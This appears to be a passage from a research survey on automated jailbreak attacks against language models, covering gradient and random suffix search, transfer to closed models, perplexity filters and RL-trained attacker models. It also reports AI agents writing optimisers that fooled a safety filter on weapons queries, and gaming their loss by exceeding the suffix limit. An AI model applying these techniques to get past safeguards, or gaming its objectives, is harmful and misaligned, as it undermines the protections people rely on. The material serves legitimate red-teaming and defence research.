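ADC is a continuous method, like PEZ and GBDA, but it converts the suffix into tokens more gradually. It starts with a mixture of many tokens at each position and narrows each mixture towards a single token during the search.

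COLD-Attack is also continuous, but it is designed to produce fluent text. It adjusts a list of token scores by following the gradient and adding random noise at each step. Its loss combines a fluency term (weight 1), a term for the target opening (weight 0.1) and a small term that steers answers away from about 100 refusal words. The gradient-based AutoDAN of Zhu, An, Huang and others has a similar aim. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, describe it as a modified GCG that produces suffixes with low perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model.

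### Random search guided by output probabilities

Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the gradient with random guesses. Their attack puts the request into a hand-written template and adds a suffix of 25 tokens. In each iteration, the program changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change if it makes a chosen first token of the answer, such as "Sure", more likely. This grey-box attack can run against a closed model if the provider reveals output probabilities.

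The starting suffix makes a large difference. In self-transfer, the search starts from a suffix that already worked on an easier request. The tests used 50 requests from AdvBench, and an answer counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, scored it 10 out of 10.

| Target | Template alone | Template and random search | With self-transfer as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
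| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with its own template | 72% | – | 100% |

Much of the attack's success on some models came from the template. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template succeeded on every request without search. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed completely, and random search barely helped until the researchers wrote a new template. The 100% success rates therefore reflect both human prompt writing and automatic search.

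The researchers also attacked R2D2, an open-weight model trained to resist GCG. The standard template with random search and self-transfer succeeded on only 12% of requests. R2D2's training gave little protection against a different template, which included an example of a harmful answer and succeeded on 90% of requests with no search.

Providers can make this search harder by limiting what they reveal. Anthropic did not offer output probabilities for its Claude models. OpenAI offered only the 20 most likely tokens, but this limit mattered little because a prompt could usually bring "Sure" into the top 20. Random variation was a bigger obstacle, because the same query to GPT-4 Turbo returned different probabilities each time, so an apparent improvement could be noise. Two earlier attacks relied on a setting that let customers raise the odds of chosen tokens, and they stopped working when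 OpenAI changed how that setting affected the reported probabilities.

### Whether the gradient is needed

RAILS, the method in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026), also uses no template. It starts from an arbitrary suffix and tries random replacements. With 20 tokens and 250,000 loss evaluations, its basic version succeeded on 42% of requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 45% for GCG, a difference within the margin of error.

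RAILS gained much more from how it chose the final suffix. GCG returns the suffix with the lowest loss. The full version of RAILS records every candidate and selects 100, half for low loss and half from scattered points in the search. It then uses a classifier to find which of these produce harmful answers on the model used for the search. This raised the success rate to about 80%, and GCG would probably benefit from the same classifier check.

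*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) also compared gradient-guided and random search, using prompt injection against AI agents that handle tasks such as email for a user. Against an agent built on Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded about 25% of the time, and a version that proposed token changes at random succeeded about 33% of the time.

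Gradients helped a great deal in one of *Claudini*'s tests. Each method had to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, within a fixed compute budget. The table gives the average loss over five models, where lower is better. The last column shows the result after Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, tried 100 configurations of the method on one of the models.

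| Method | Approach | Original settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO-Attack | Coordinate search | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| I-GCG | Coordinate search | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | Coordinate search | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| GCG | Coordinate search | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| ADC | Continuous | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| PEZ | Continuous | 11.21 | – |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues' search | Random | 12.33 | – |
| RAILS | Random | 13.01 | – |
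| COLD-Attack | Continuous | 17.77 | – |

The results probably differ because the targets differ in difficulty. Many suffixes can make an agreeable opening more likely, so random guesses find one fairly soon. Far fewer can force the model to output ten unrelated tokens, so a gradient saves a lot of searching in that case. The test also removes everything specific to jailbreaking, including COLD-Attack's fluency term and the template of Andriushchenko and colleagues, so a method that does poorly here may still work well as a jailbreak.

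GCG's row in the table shows that tuning its settings lowered its loss to 3.26, the same loss that TAO-Attack reached with its original settings. Some of the apparent progress since 2023 may therefore come from comparing carefully tuned new methods with an untuned GCG. *Claudini* urges researchers to tune the older methods as thoroughly as their own.

### AI agents as designers of optimisers

In the main experiment in *Claudini*, AI agents started with the code and results of the 33 methods and tried to write better ones. An agent read the existing results, wrote a new optimiser, ran it within a fixed compute budget, and used the result to plan the next version. The agents did not write prompts or suffixes themselves. Most runs used Claude Opus 4.6.

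One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that filters messages by labelling them safe or unsafe under a given policy. An attack succeeded if a 30-token suffix made the filter label a harmful query safe. This is only the first step in jailbreaking a filtered service, and the test did not measure whether a model then gave a harmful answer. The agents developed their methods on one query, and the researchers tested those methods on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best method from earlier research, I-GCG, succeeded on 48% of the 40 queries. The best methods from two independent agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

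Most of the gains came from recombining known techniques. In one run, the best method combined MAC's momentum with TAO-Attack's way of scoring candidates. In the other, it combined an earlier variant of GCG with a standard technique that changes a few tokens when progress stops and resumes the search from there. Most of the agents' versions changed only settings, so part of their lead over I-GCG probably comes from tuning.

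The agents relied heavily on the library. In the random-token test on Qwen-2.5-7B, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with all 33 methods. When it started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, even though it found Probe Sampling online and used it. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it.

Methods from the random-token runs also worked on a task the agents had never seen. The task was to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, output the word "Hacked" instead of following its user's instruction. The best agent-written methods succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method.

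Some agents found ways to lower the loss without improving the attack. In one run, Opus 4.6 eventually lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, tried many random starting points and began each search from the previous best suffix. This reduced the loss on the training query but not on the held-out ones. GPT-5.5 put the random target tokens into the starting suffix and got the lowest test loss of any agent, 0.04, but the resulting method did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the tuned older methods.

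All these methods need the target's weights, so against a closed model they depend on transfer.

### GCG suffixes on closed models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues built three suffixes on open-weight models, two on Vicuna alone and one on Vicuna and Guanaco together. They tested the suffixes on closed models with 388 harmful requests not used in the search.

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
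|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the above kinds (ensemble) | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, the attacker gets four attempts per request, one with each of the three suffixes and one with all three joined. Attacks on PaLM 2 had even more chances, because the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them succeeded. Joining the suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the long string and replied with a request for clarification.

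A single suffix raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from 1.8% to 47.4%, although nobody outside OpenAI could compute the model's gradients. On Claude 2, the four attempts combined succeeded on only about eight of the 388 requests.

### Why suffixes transfer

Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack succeeded on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Researchers had already found that attacks on image classifiers transfer more easily between a model and an imitation of it. This would explain the lower success rates on Claude 2 even if Claude 2 is not inherently harder to attack. Another possible reason for the lower rates is that Claude's chat website appeared to filter some prompts before they reached the model. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations cannot fully explain the transfer, though, because the suffixes also worked on PaLM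 2 and Claude Instant.

A suffix can also become too specialised. As GCG ran, transfer to closed models improved and then declined, while the loss on the open models kept falling or levelled off. Nurlanov and colleagues similarly found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model used in the search, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the model. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in the numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt, its activations:

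v = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. If a is the activation for a request alone and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

push = a · v − a′ · v

For example, if a · v is 8 and the suffix lowers it to 3, the push is 5, and the request looks more like a harmless one in this respect.

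Ball and colleagues built 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four small open-weight models and tried them on requests other than the ones they were built for. On all four models, suffixes that produced a larger push away from refusal succeeded more often. Push was the strongest predictor they measured on every model except Vicuna, where how strongly the request alone pointed towards refusal was a stronger predictor. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one was a weak predictor. Adding push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 raised the success rate only slightly, from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings.

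This explains transfer between requests better than transfer between models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the better defended model, worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse, and push again predicted which ones transferred. Transfer from Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2 succeeded too rarely to analyse. The result suggests that suffixes able to overcome thorough refusal training may also overcome weaker training in another model, but the study tested only one pair of small models, which is weak evidence.

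Small changes to a model may stop transfer. *Snare* (2026), which presents a defence against suffix attacks, reports that suffixes transferred much less well between a model and a version of it adapted with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning.

### Later transfer results

By 2025, GCG suffixes were succeeding much less often on closed models. *Sugar-Coated Poison* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on all 520 harmful requests in a version of AdvBench. GCG succeeded on 42.9% of them against GPT-3.5, 1.7% against GPT-4 and none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MAC and COLD-Attack did no better against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and COLD-Attack's success rate against Claude was 0.2%.

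Part of the fall from 46.9% to 1.7% on GPT-4 may come from differences between the two studies, which used different suffixes, requests and judges. The higher figure also allows four attempts. Wu and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, only three months newer than the one Zou and colleagues had attacked, so better safety training in later generations of models cannot explain the drop. Zou and colleagues had told OpenAI and other developers about the attack before publishing it, which may have led to countermeasures against it.

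Other transfer attacks kept working for longer. Andriushchenko and colleagues used random search on GPT-4 to find a suffix, added it to their hand-written template and sent the result to Claude models several times per request. The attack succeeded on 96% of 50 requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% with Claude 3 Sonnet, but on none with Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. In another study, GCG's suffixes never worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they were not combined with a hand-written template.

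RAILS improved transfer by searching on more varied models at once. It uses only each model's loss on the same text, so unlike GCG it can combine models with different tokenisers. Its transferred suffixes succeeded on 82.9% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers allowed up to 20 suffixes per request, and no single mixture of models achieved all three results. The mixture that did best on GPT-3.5 and Gemini reached 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. All these percentages are multiples of 1/41, which suggests a set of 41 requests. The difference between 12.2% and 22.0% would then be only four requests.

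Hofer and colleagues provide the best evidence on newer models, though their evidence is for prompt injection. They took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. In the table, a single-task string targets one particular situation, and a universal string has to work across many situations.

| Target | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
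| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect on a Qwen model almost 60 times larger, so size alone did little to stop them. They mostly failed outside the Qwen family, which fits Zou and colleagues' idea that transfer depends on resemblance between models. But the attacker used only one small source model, and a varied mixture of source models might have worked better. The closed models date from 2025, so results on them are only a rough guide to their successors.

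### Detecting nonsense with perplexity

A provider does not need to know a particular suffix to notice that it is strange. For a text of n tokens, the log perplexity is the average surprise per token:

log PPL = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word makes some continuations much more likely than others. GCG prompts have high perplexity because GCG chooses tokens only for their effect on the target's answer, so most of them are very unlikely given the text before them.

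Suppose a request has 20 tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each, and a suffix adds 20 tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 447, which is easy to flag. If the attacker puts the same suffix after 380 tokens of ordinary text, the perplexity falls to about 27, close to normal. A windowed filter can still detect the suffix because it scores short stretches separately, and a ten-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000.

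Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on five open-weight models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so that all of those requests would pass. At most 1% of prompts with GCG suffixes passed the basic filter, and none passed the windowed one.

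The basic filter also blocked an average of 6% of normal instructions from a public test set, and the windowed filter blocked 9%. With Vicuna as the scoring model, the rates were 11% and 15%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high to reject every flagged prompt outright. A provider could instead send flagged prompts to a second check, or have another model paraphrase them, which tends to destroy a suffix while keeping the meaning of an honest request.

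A looser threshold lets more attacks through. Nurlanov and colleagues set a filter to block 5% of real user prompts and tested it on Llama 2. GCG still succeeded on 14% of requests and RAILS on 38%.

### What fluency costs the attacker

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and fluent. Jain and colleagues gave GCG this combined loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity

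With α = 0 this is ordinary GCG, and larger values put more weight on fluency. With α = 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack was much weaker. Above 0.1, the attack worked no better than sending the plain request. Fluency conflicts with reducing the target loss because few tokens are likely at any position, and the replacements that most reduce the loss are seldom among them.

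Shortening the suffix to ten tokens eased the conflict somewhat. With α = 0.1 and no filter, ten-token suffixes succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 32% for 20 tokens and 34% for five. Ten-token suffixes also passed the windowed filter most often, 32% of the time. If passing the filter and producing a jailbreak are independent, about 17% of the ten-token attacks would do both.

These figures apply to GCG with one added term and a fixed budget, and a better optimiser might lose less. Jain and colleagues noted that GCG already needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers, which limits the attacker's search for a suffix that also meets a second condition. In Wu and colleagues' comparison on GPT-3.5, COLD-Attack, which gives fluency the largest weight in its loss, succeeded on 34.2% of requests and GCG on 42.9%.

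This conflict does not arise for prompts that people or language models write in ordinary prose, and a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag them. The filter therefore helps against nonsense suffixes but does little to stop PAIR, TAP or a copied persona prompt.

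## Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's weights using the results of past attacks. Training can take thousands of queries, but the trained attacker can then write a prompt for a new request straight away. PAIR and TAP leave their attacker model's weights unchanged, so they start a new search for every request.

### Policy, action, reward and update

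In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available in the current situation, or state. The program picks an action according to these probabilities and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action worked. Training then adjusts the policy's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

Researchers have built attackers with two kinds of policy:

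| | Small policy that chooses edits | Language model that writes the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| State | The current prompt | The request and any earlier turns of the conversation |
| Action | One of a few fixed edits, such as "shorten" | The next token, and so in the end a whole prompt |
| Reward | A score for the target's answer | A score for the target's answer |
| What the update changes | The weights of a small network | The weights of the language model |

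The basic update moves the weights in the direction

A · ∇ log π(action | state)

where π is the policy and A, the advantage, is how much better the reward was than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The gradient is the attacker's own. The target only has to supply an answer for scoring, so black-box access is enough.

### Small policies that choose among edits

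GPTFuzzer alters jailbreak templates in one of five ways, chosen at random. RLbreaker, from *When LLM Meets DRL* by Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024), trains a small neural network to choose the alteration. At each step, a text encoder converts the current prompt into a vector, and the network uses it to calculate a probability for each alteration. GPT-3.5 makes the chosen alteration, and the target model answers the new prompt. During training, RLbreaker makes up to five alterations before starting again with another template and request.

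The reward is the similarity between the target's answer and a reference answer, which an uncensored version of Vicuna wrote in advance. If a and b are lists of numbers that represent the two texts, the reward is their cosine similarity:

r = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If the cooking assistant that must not explain onion soup gives a recipe for another soup, that response would probably score higher than a refusal and lower than an onion soup recipe, so the attacker policy can learn from partial progress.

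Chen and colleagues trained RLbreaker on 40% of the requests in AdvBench and tested it on the rest, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Target | RLbreaker | GPTFuzzer | AutoDAN (genetic) | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 52.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 100% | 56.9% | 67.5% | 15.0% | 11.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.9% | 10.3% | – | 9.1% | – |

PAIR's 9.1% on GPT-3.5 is far below the 51% reported in its own paper, so the size of RLbreaker's lead probably depends on the requests, budgets and judge. Chen and colleagues' comparison of RLbreaker with its own variants is more informative. Success fell noticeably when they replaced the trained network with random choice or with a language model that picked the edits. A policy that instead added single tokens to the end of the request never succeeded, because it had to choose from a whole vocabulary at every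 step and started with no knowledge of language.

The trained policy transferred better from a strong target to a weak one than the other way round. It succeeded on 75% of requests against Vicuna-7B after training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but on 20% against Llama 2 after training on Vicuna. Ball and colleagues found the same asymmetry for GCG suffixes.

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024) object in *PathSeeker* to using reference answers, since a target may give harmful help that looks nothing like the reference. Their method trains two small policies, one to choose among GPTFuzzer's five template edits and the other to choose among five edits to the request, such as softening its tone or splitting it into parts. The reward combines a judge's confidence that the answer is harmful with a measure of how varied its vocabulary is, because Lin and colleagues had noticed that vocabulary became richer as a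 model moved from refusal to compliance. They report a higher average success rate than five earlier attacks over 13 models. The vocabulary measure suits targets that refuse in a few stock phrases, but it could mislead the attacker when a target has learned to give long, safe answers.

### Language models that write the whole prompt

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write the entire prompt, a question meant to make a chatbot reply offensively. The chatbot was built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Any offensive reply counted, so the search was broader than one for a jailbreak, which has to make the model answer a particular request.

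The researchers first had another copy of Gopher write 500,000 questions. According to a classifier, 18,444 of these (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They fine-tuned the attacker on the successful questions, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the classifier's score. The most successful attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time.

Most later methods of this kind use a similar objective. They maximise

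average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the attacker in training, π₀ is the attacker before this stage, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β again sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the attacker close to its starting model, which already writes fluent text. Without it, the attacker could drift into gibberish or produce the same prompt every time.

### From PPO to GRPO

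Training needs a baseline to decide whether a reward was better than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, usually trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts this prediction from the actual one. It also limits how far the policy can move in response to one batch of results. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability when the program collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

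min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 20% likelier brings no further gain, and neither does making a bad one more than 20% less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the second model. The attacker writes a group of G prompts for the same request, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The advantage of prompt i is

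Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Every token in a prompt gets that prompt's advantage. One training round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes G prompts for each request.
2. The target answers them, and a judge turns each answer into a reward.
3. The program calculates the advantages within each group.
4. It updates the attacker with the clipped objective above, minus β times a penalty for drift.

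For each token, a common estimate of the drift is u − log u − 1, where u is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the attacker has doubled a token's probability, u is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19.

Suppose the attacker writes four prompts to get the onion soup recipe and only the first works. The rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0), with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The first prompt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. The update makes the first prompt more likely and the rest less likely.

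If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all four succeed. When each prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate per prompt | Useful groups, G = 4 | Useful groups, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
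| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% |

The main difficulty in training these attackers is that an untrained attacker rarely succeeds against a well-defended target. It needs some successes before it can learn to succeed more often, so nearly all its early attempts give it nothing to learn from.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate tiny differences. Rewards of (0.01, 0, 0, 0) give the same advantages as (1, 0, 0, 0), although the first group may contain only noise in the judge's scores. To counter this, *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.1 to the standard deviation. The best prompt's advantage then falls to 0.07 in the first group but only to 1.41 in the second.

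### Three remedies for sparse success

One remedy is to first train the attacker to imitate examples of successful attacks, as Perez and colleagues did, so that it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work. *No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated their experiment on a small scale with GPT-2 models, using two attackers with different initial success rates. Reinforcement learning raised one attacker's success rate from 42% to 69% but left the other's at 4%.

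Another remedy is to give partial credit. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues have a judge mark the target's answer from 0 to 10 for relevance to the request (a), harmfulness (c) and detail (d). The reward is

a · (c + d) / 200

An off-topic answer earns no reward, however harmful or detailed it is. An answer with a = 8, c = 3 and d = 2 earns 0.2. If the target model refuses the other three prompts in the group outright, the prompt that produced this answer gets an advantage of +1.73, so the group is still useful for training even though no attack succeeded. However, the attacker may learn to collect partial rewards for a while instead of looking for a complete success.

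Researchers can also train the attacker on easier targets first. If they have a model's weights, they can weaken its safety training, train the attacker against the weakened version, and then move on to stronger versions.

### Jailbreak-R1

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, combined imitation with progressively harder targets. Their attacker is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and writes a plan before each prompt. Training has three stages:

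1. In the cold start, the attacker imitates 2,000 examples, each with a plan and an attack prompt. The researchers based these on an existing collection of jailbreaks.
2. In the warm-up, it trains with GRPO in groups of six, without a target. A prompt earns 1 point if a classifier finds that it still asks for the original information, and up to 1 more for being unlike the others in its group.
3. In the final stage, a prompt that jailbreaks the target earns 1 point plus the same bonus for being different, and a failed prompt earns nothing. The attacker faces three weakened versions of the target, starting with the weakest.

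Guo and colleagues made three weakened versions of the target by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples for one, two or three passes, with more passes producing a weaker target. When they trained the attacker against only the original target, it succeeded so rarely that its reward never rose steadily. The diversity bonus also helps once the attacker becomes good, because even if all six prompts in a group succeed, their rewards still differ and the attacker can learn from them.

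The tests used HarmBench. The table compares the full method with a version without a cold start and with the best result from seven earlier methods, including PAIR, TAP and the genetic AutoDAN.

| Target | Jailbreak-R1 | Without cold start | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 53.5% | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 36.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% | 30.5% | 31.5% |
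| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 65.5% | 53.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 89.5% | 91.5% | 88.5% |

Imitation added about nine points on average and made the prompts more varied. It helped least on Vicuna, which is so easy to attack that successful attacks were never rare.

The comparison with earlier methods is less reliable. The training requests included 397 from HarmBench, and Guo and colleagues do not describe removing the ones used in the test. Part of Jailbreak-R1's lead may therefore come from training on the test requests. That would not explain the benefit of the cold start, since the versions with and without it were trained on the same requests.

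Further training against Llama 2 made the attacker more specialised, raising its success rate on that model by 3.8 percentage points and lowering it on Llama 3 by 4.3. Jailbreak-R1 also writes single prompts, so it cannot respond to a refusal, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that safety classifiers easily detect its attacks.

### Why a trained attacker settles on one trick

In Perez and colleagues' most successful run, 78% of the attacker model's questions contained the word "invisible". The model had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible because this often led to an offensive reply, and nothing in the reward encouraged other kinds of questions.

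As in safety training, ideal training under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of one trick against another by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. Suppose an attacker starts out equally likely to use two tricks, which succeed 90% and 80% of the time. After training with β = 0.02, it uses the better one about 148 times as often as the other, compared with about 1.6 times as often with β = 0.2.

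A large β can keep the attacker from making much use of a trick that is effective but rare in the starting model. If one in 1,000 of the starting model's prompts uses a trick that works 90% of the time, and the rest always fail, an attacker trained with β = 0.2 will use that trick only about 8% of the time. In practice, training can also collapse onto one of two equally good tricks, because the attacker reinforces whichever it finds first.

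Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, found the same trade-off in experiments, and no value of β gave both effective and varied prompts. Making the attacker choose its words more randomly helped only a little, because an attacker can vary its wording and still repeat old ideas. They therefore added a reward for novelty, so that the attacker maximises the average of

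R − β · KL + randomness bonus + λ₁ · B₁ + λ₂ · B₂

B₁ is higher when a prompt shares fewer word sequences with earlier prompts, and B₂ is higher when its meaning is less similar to theirs. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each kind of novelty counts. The attacker earns less reward each time it repeats a trick, which pushes it to find others. In tests on two instruction-following models, adding these novelty terms produced more varied prompts and more toxic replies, probably because wider exploration found weaknesses that an attacker trained without them missed.

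Novelty rewards have weaknesses too. Random text is novel, so a reward for novelty alone would encourage gibberish. Of the five reinforcement-learning methods that *RedRFT* (2025) compares, four reward novelty or variety, and two of these also constrain gibberish. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past prompts encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

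*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates the choice of an attack's goal from the method used to achieve it. A language model first generates thousands of different goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker model then makes several attempts at the same goal and earns a reward for differing from its earlier attempts.

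Two prompts can differ in subject and still use the same trick. For example, an attacker might ask for onion soup and then for tomato soup, each time in a scene about a chef and an apprentice. Beutel and colleagues represent each prompt as a list of numbers and subtract the part that the attacker's goals can account for. What remains should mostly reflect style, and they compute the novelty reward by comparing only that part across prompts. They multiply this reward by the rewards for success and brevity, so a novel prompt that fails receives little reward. They reward brevity because the attacker could otherwise make prompts look different by padding them.

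The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, the first success rate is measured with a general moderation filter and the second with a test written for the particular goal. Higher variety scores are better.

| Attacker | Harmful by general filter | Achieved its goal | Variety of prompts | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | – | 0.24 | 0.67 |
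| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty reward | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal-specific reward, single attempts | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, novelty reward | 86% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, novelty of style only | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The reward for novel style restored much of the variety that plain training had removed, but lowered the success rate. The novelty reward from Hong and colleagues gave very unstable results, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points over three runs.

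Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by keeping the attacker's choice of tokens random. Without this, their attacker almost always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for randomness widened the range of settings, but most were still fictional or professional scenarios, and the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A second method kept the token choices random without lowering the success rate, but the attacks were no more varied. They conclude that a reward has to measure how varied the strategies are, which is closer to what Beutel and colleagues did.

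### Learning to fool the judge

In Beutel and colleagues' table, plain reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time when judged by the general filter and 0% when judged by the goal-specific test. The attacker had trained only on the filter's score, so it learned to set off the filter regardless of the request. Even when half the reward came from the goal-specific test, the attacker mostly optimized for the filter's half, which was easier to obtain.

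A judge that makes mistakes creates a similar problem. Suppose a target gives real help in response to 1% of ordinary attack prompts, and the judge wrongly flags 20% of its harmless answers to cooking questions. An attacker that switches to cooking questions earns 20 times as much reward on average without finding any weakness in the target. In GRPO, if the judge wrongly marks one of four failed attempts as a success, that attempt gets the same +1.73 as a real success would. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many groups, but the attacker learns to repeat whatever causes a consistent mistake.

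Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, according to a classifier. This count may overstate how many real failures the attacker found, because the replies in all four examples they print look harmless. In one, Llama 2 politely explains that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gives this reply a 94% probability of being toxic.

Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia checked the verdicts of a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, that scored attacks on the safeguards of a financial service. They selected 274 apparent successes where the judge's explanation suggested that it had credited the wrong kind of failure, and one of the researchers reviewed all 274 by hand. None of the attacks had achieved its goal. Because the researchers chose only cases that looked suspicious, the result can't be used to estimate how often the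 judge is wrong overall. They also point out that a judge's mistake does not prove that the attacker has learned to exploit it.

A different judge, the commercial decision model Jev, correctly rejected 223 of the 274. Training another model, Laya, on Opus's verdicts raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92% of cases. But Laya may also have learned Opus's mistakes, so the higher agreement does not show that it is a better judge.

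In another test by Liu and colleagues, the attacker has to disguise a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, so that a detector misses it. The attacker could also get past the detector by leaving the data out, so their program checks that the data is present before it gives any reward.

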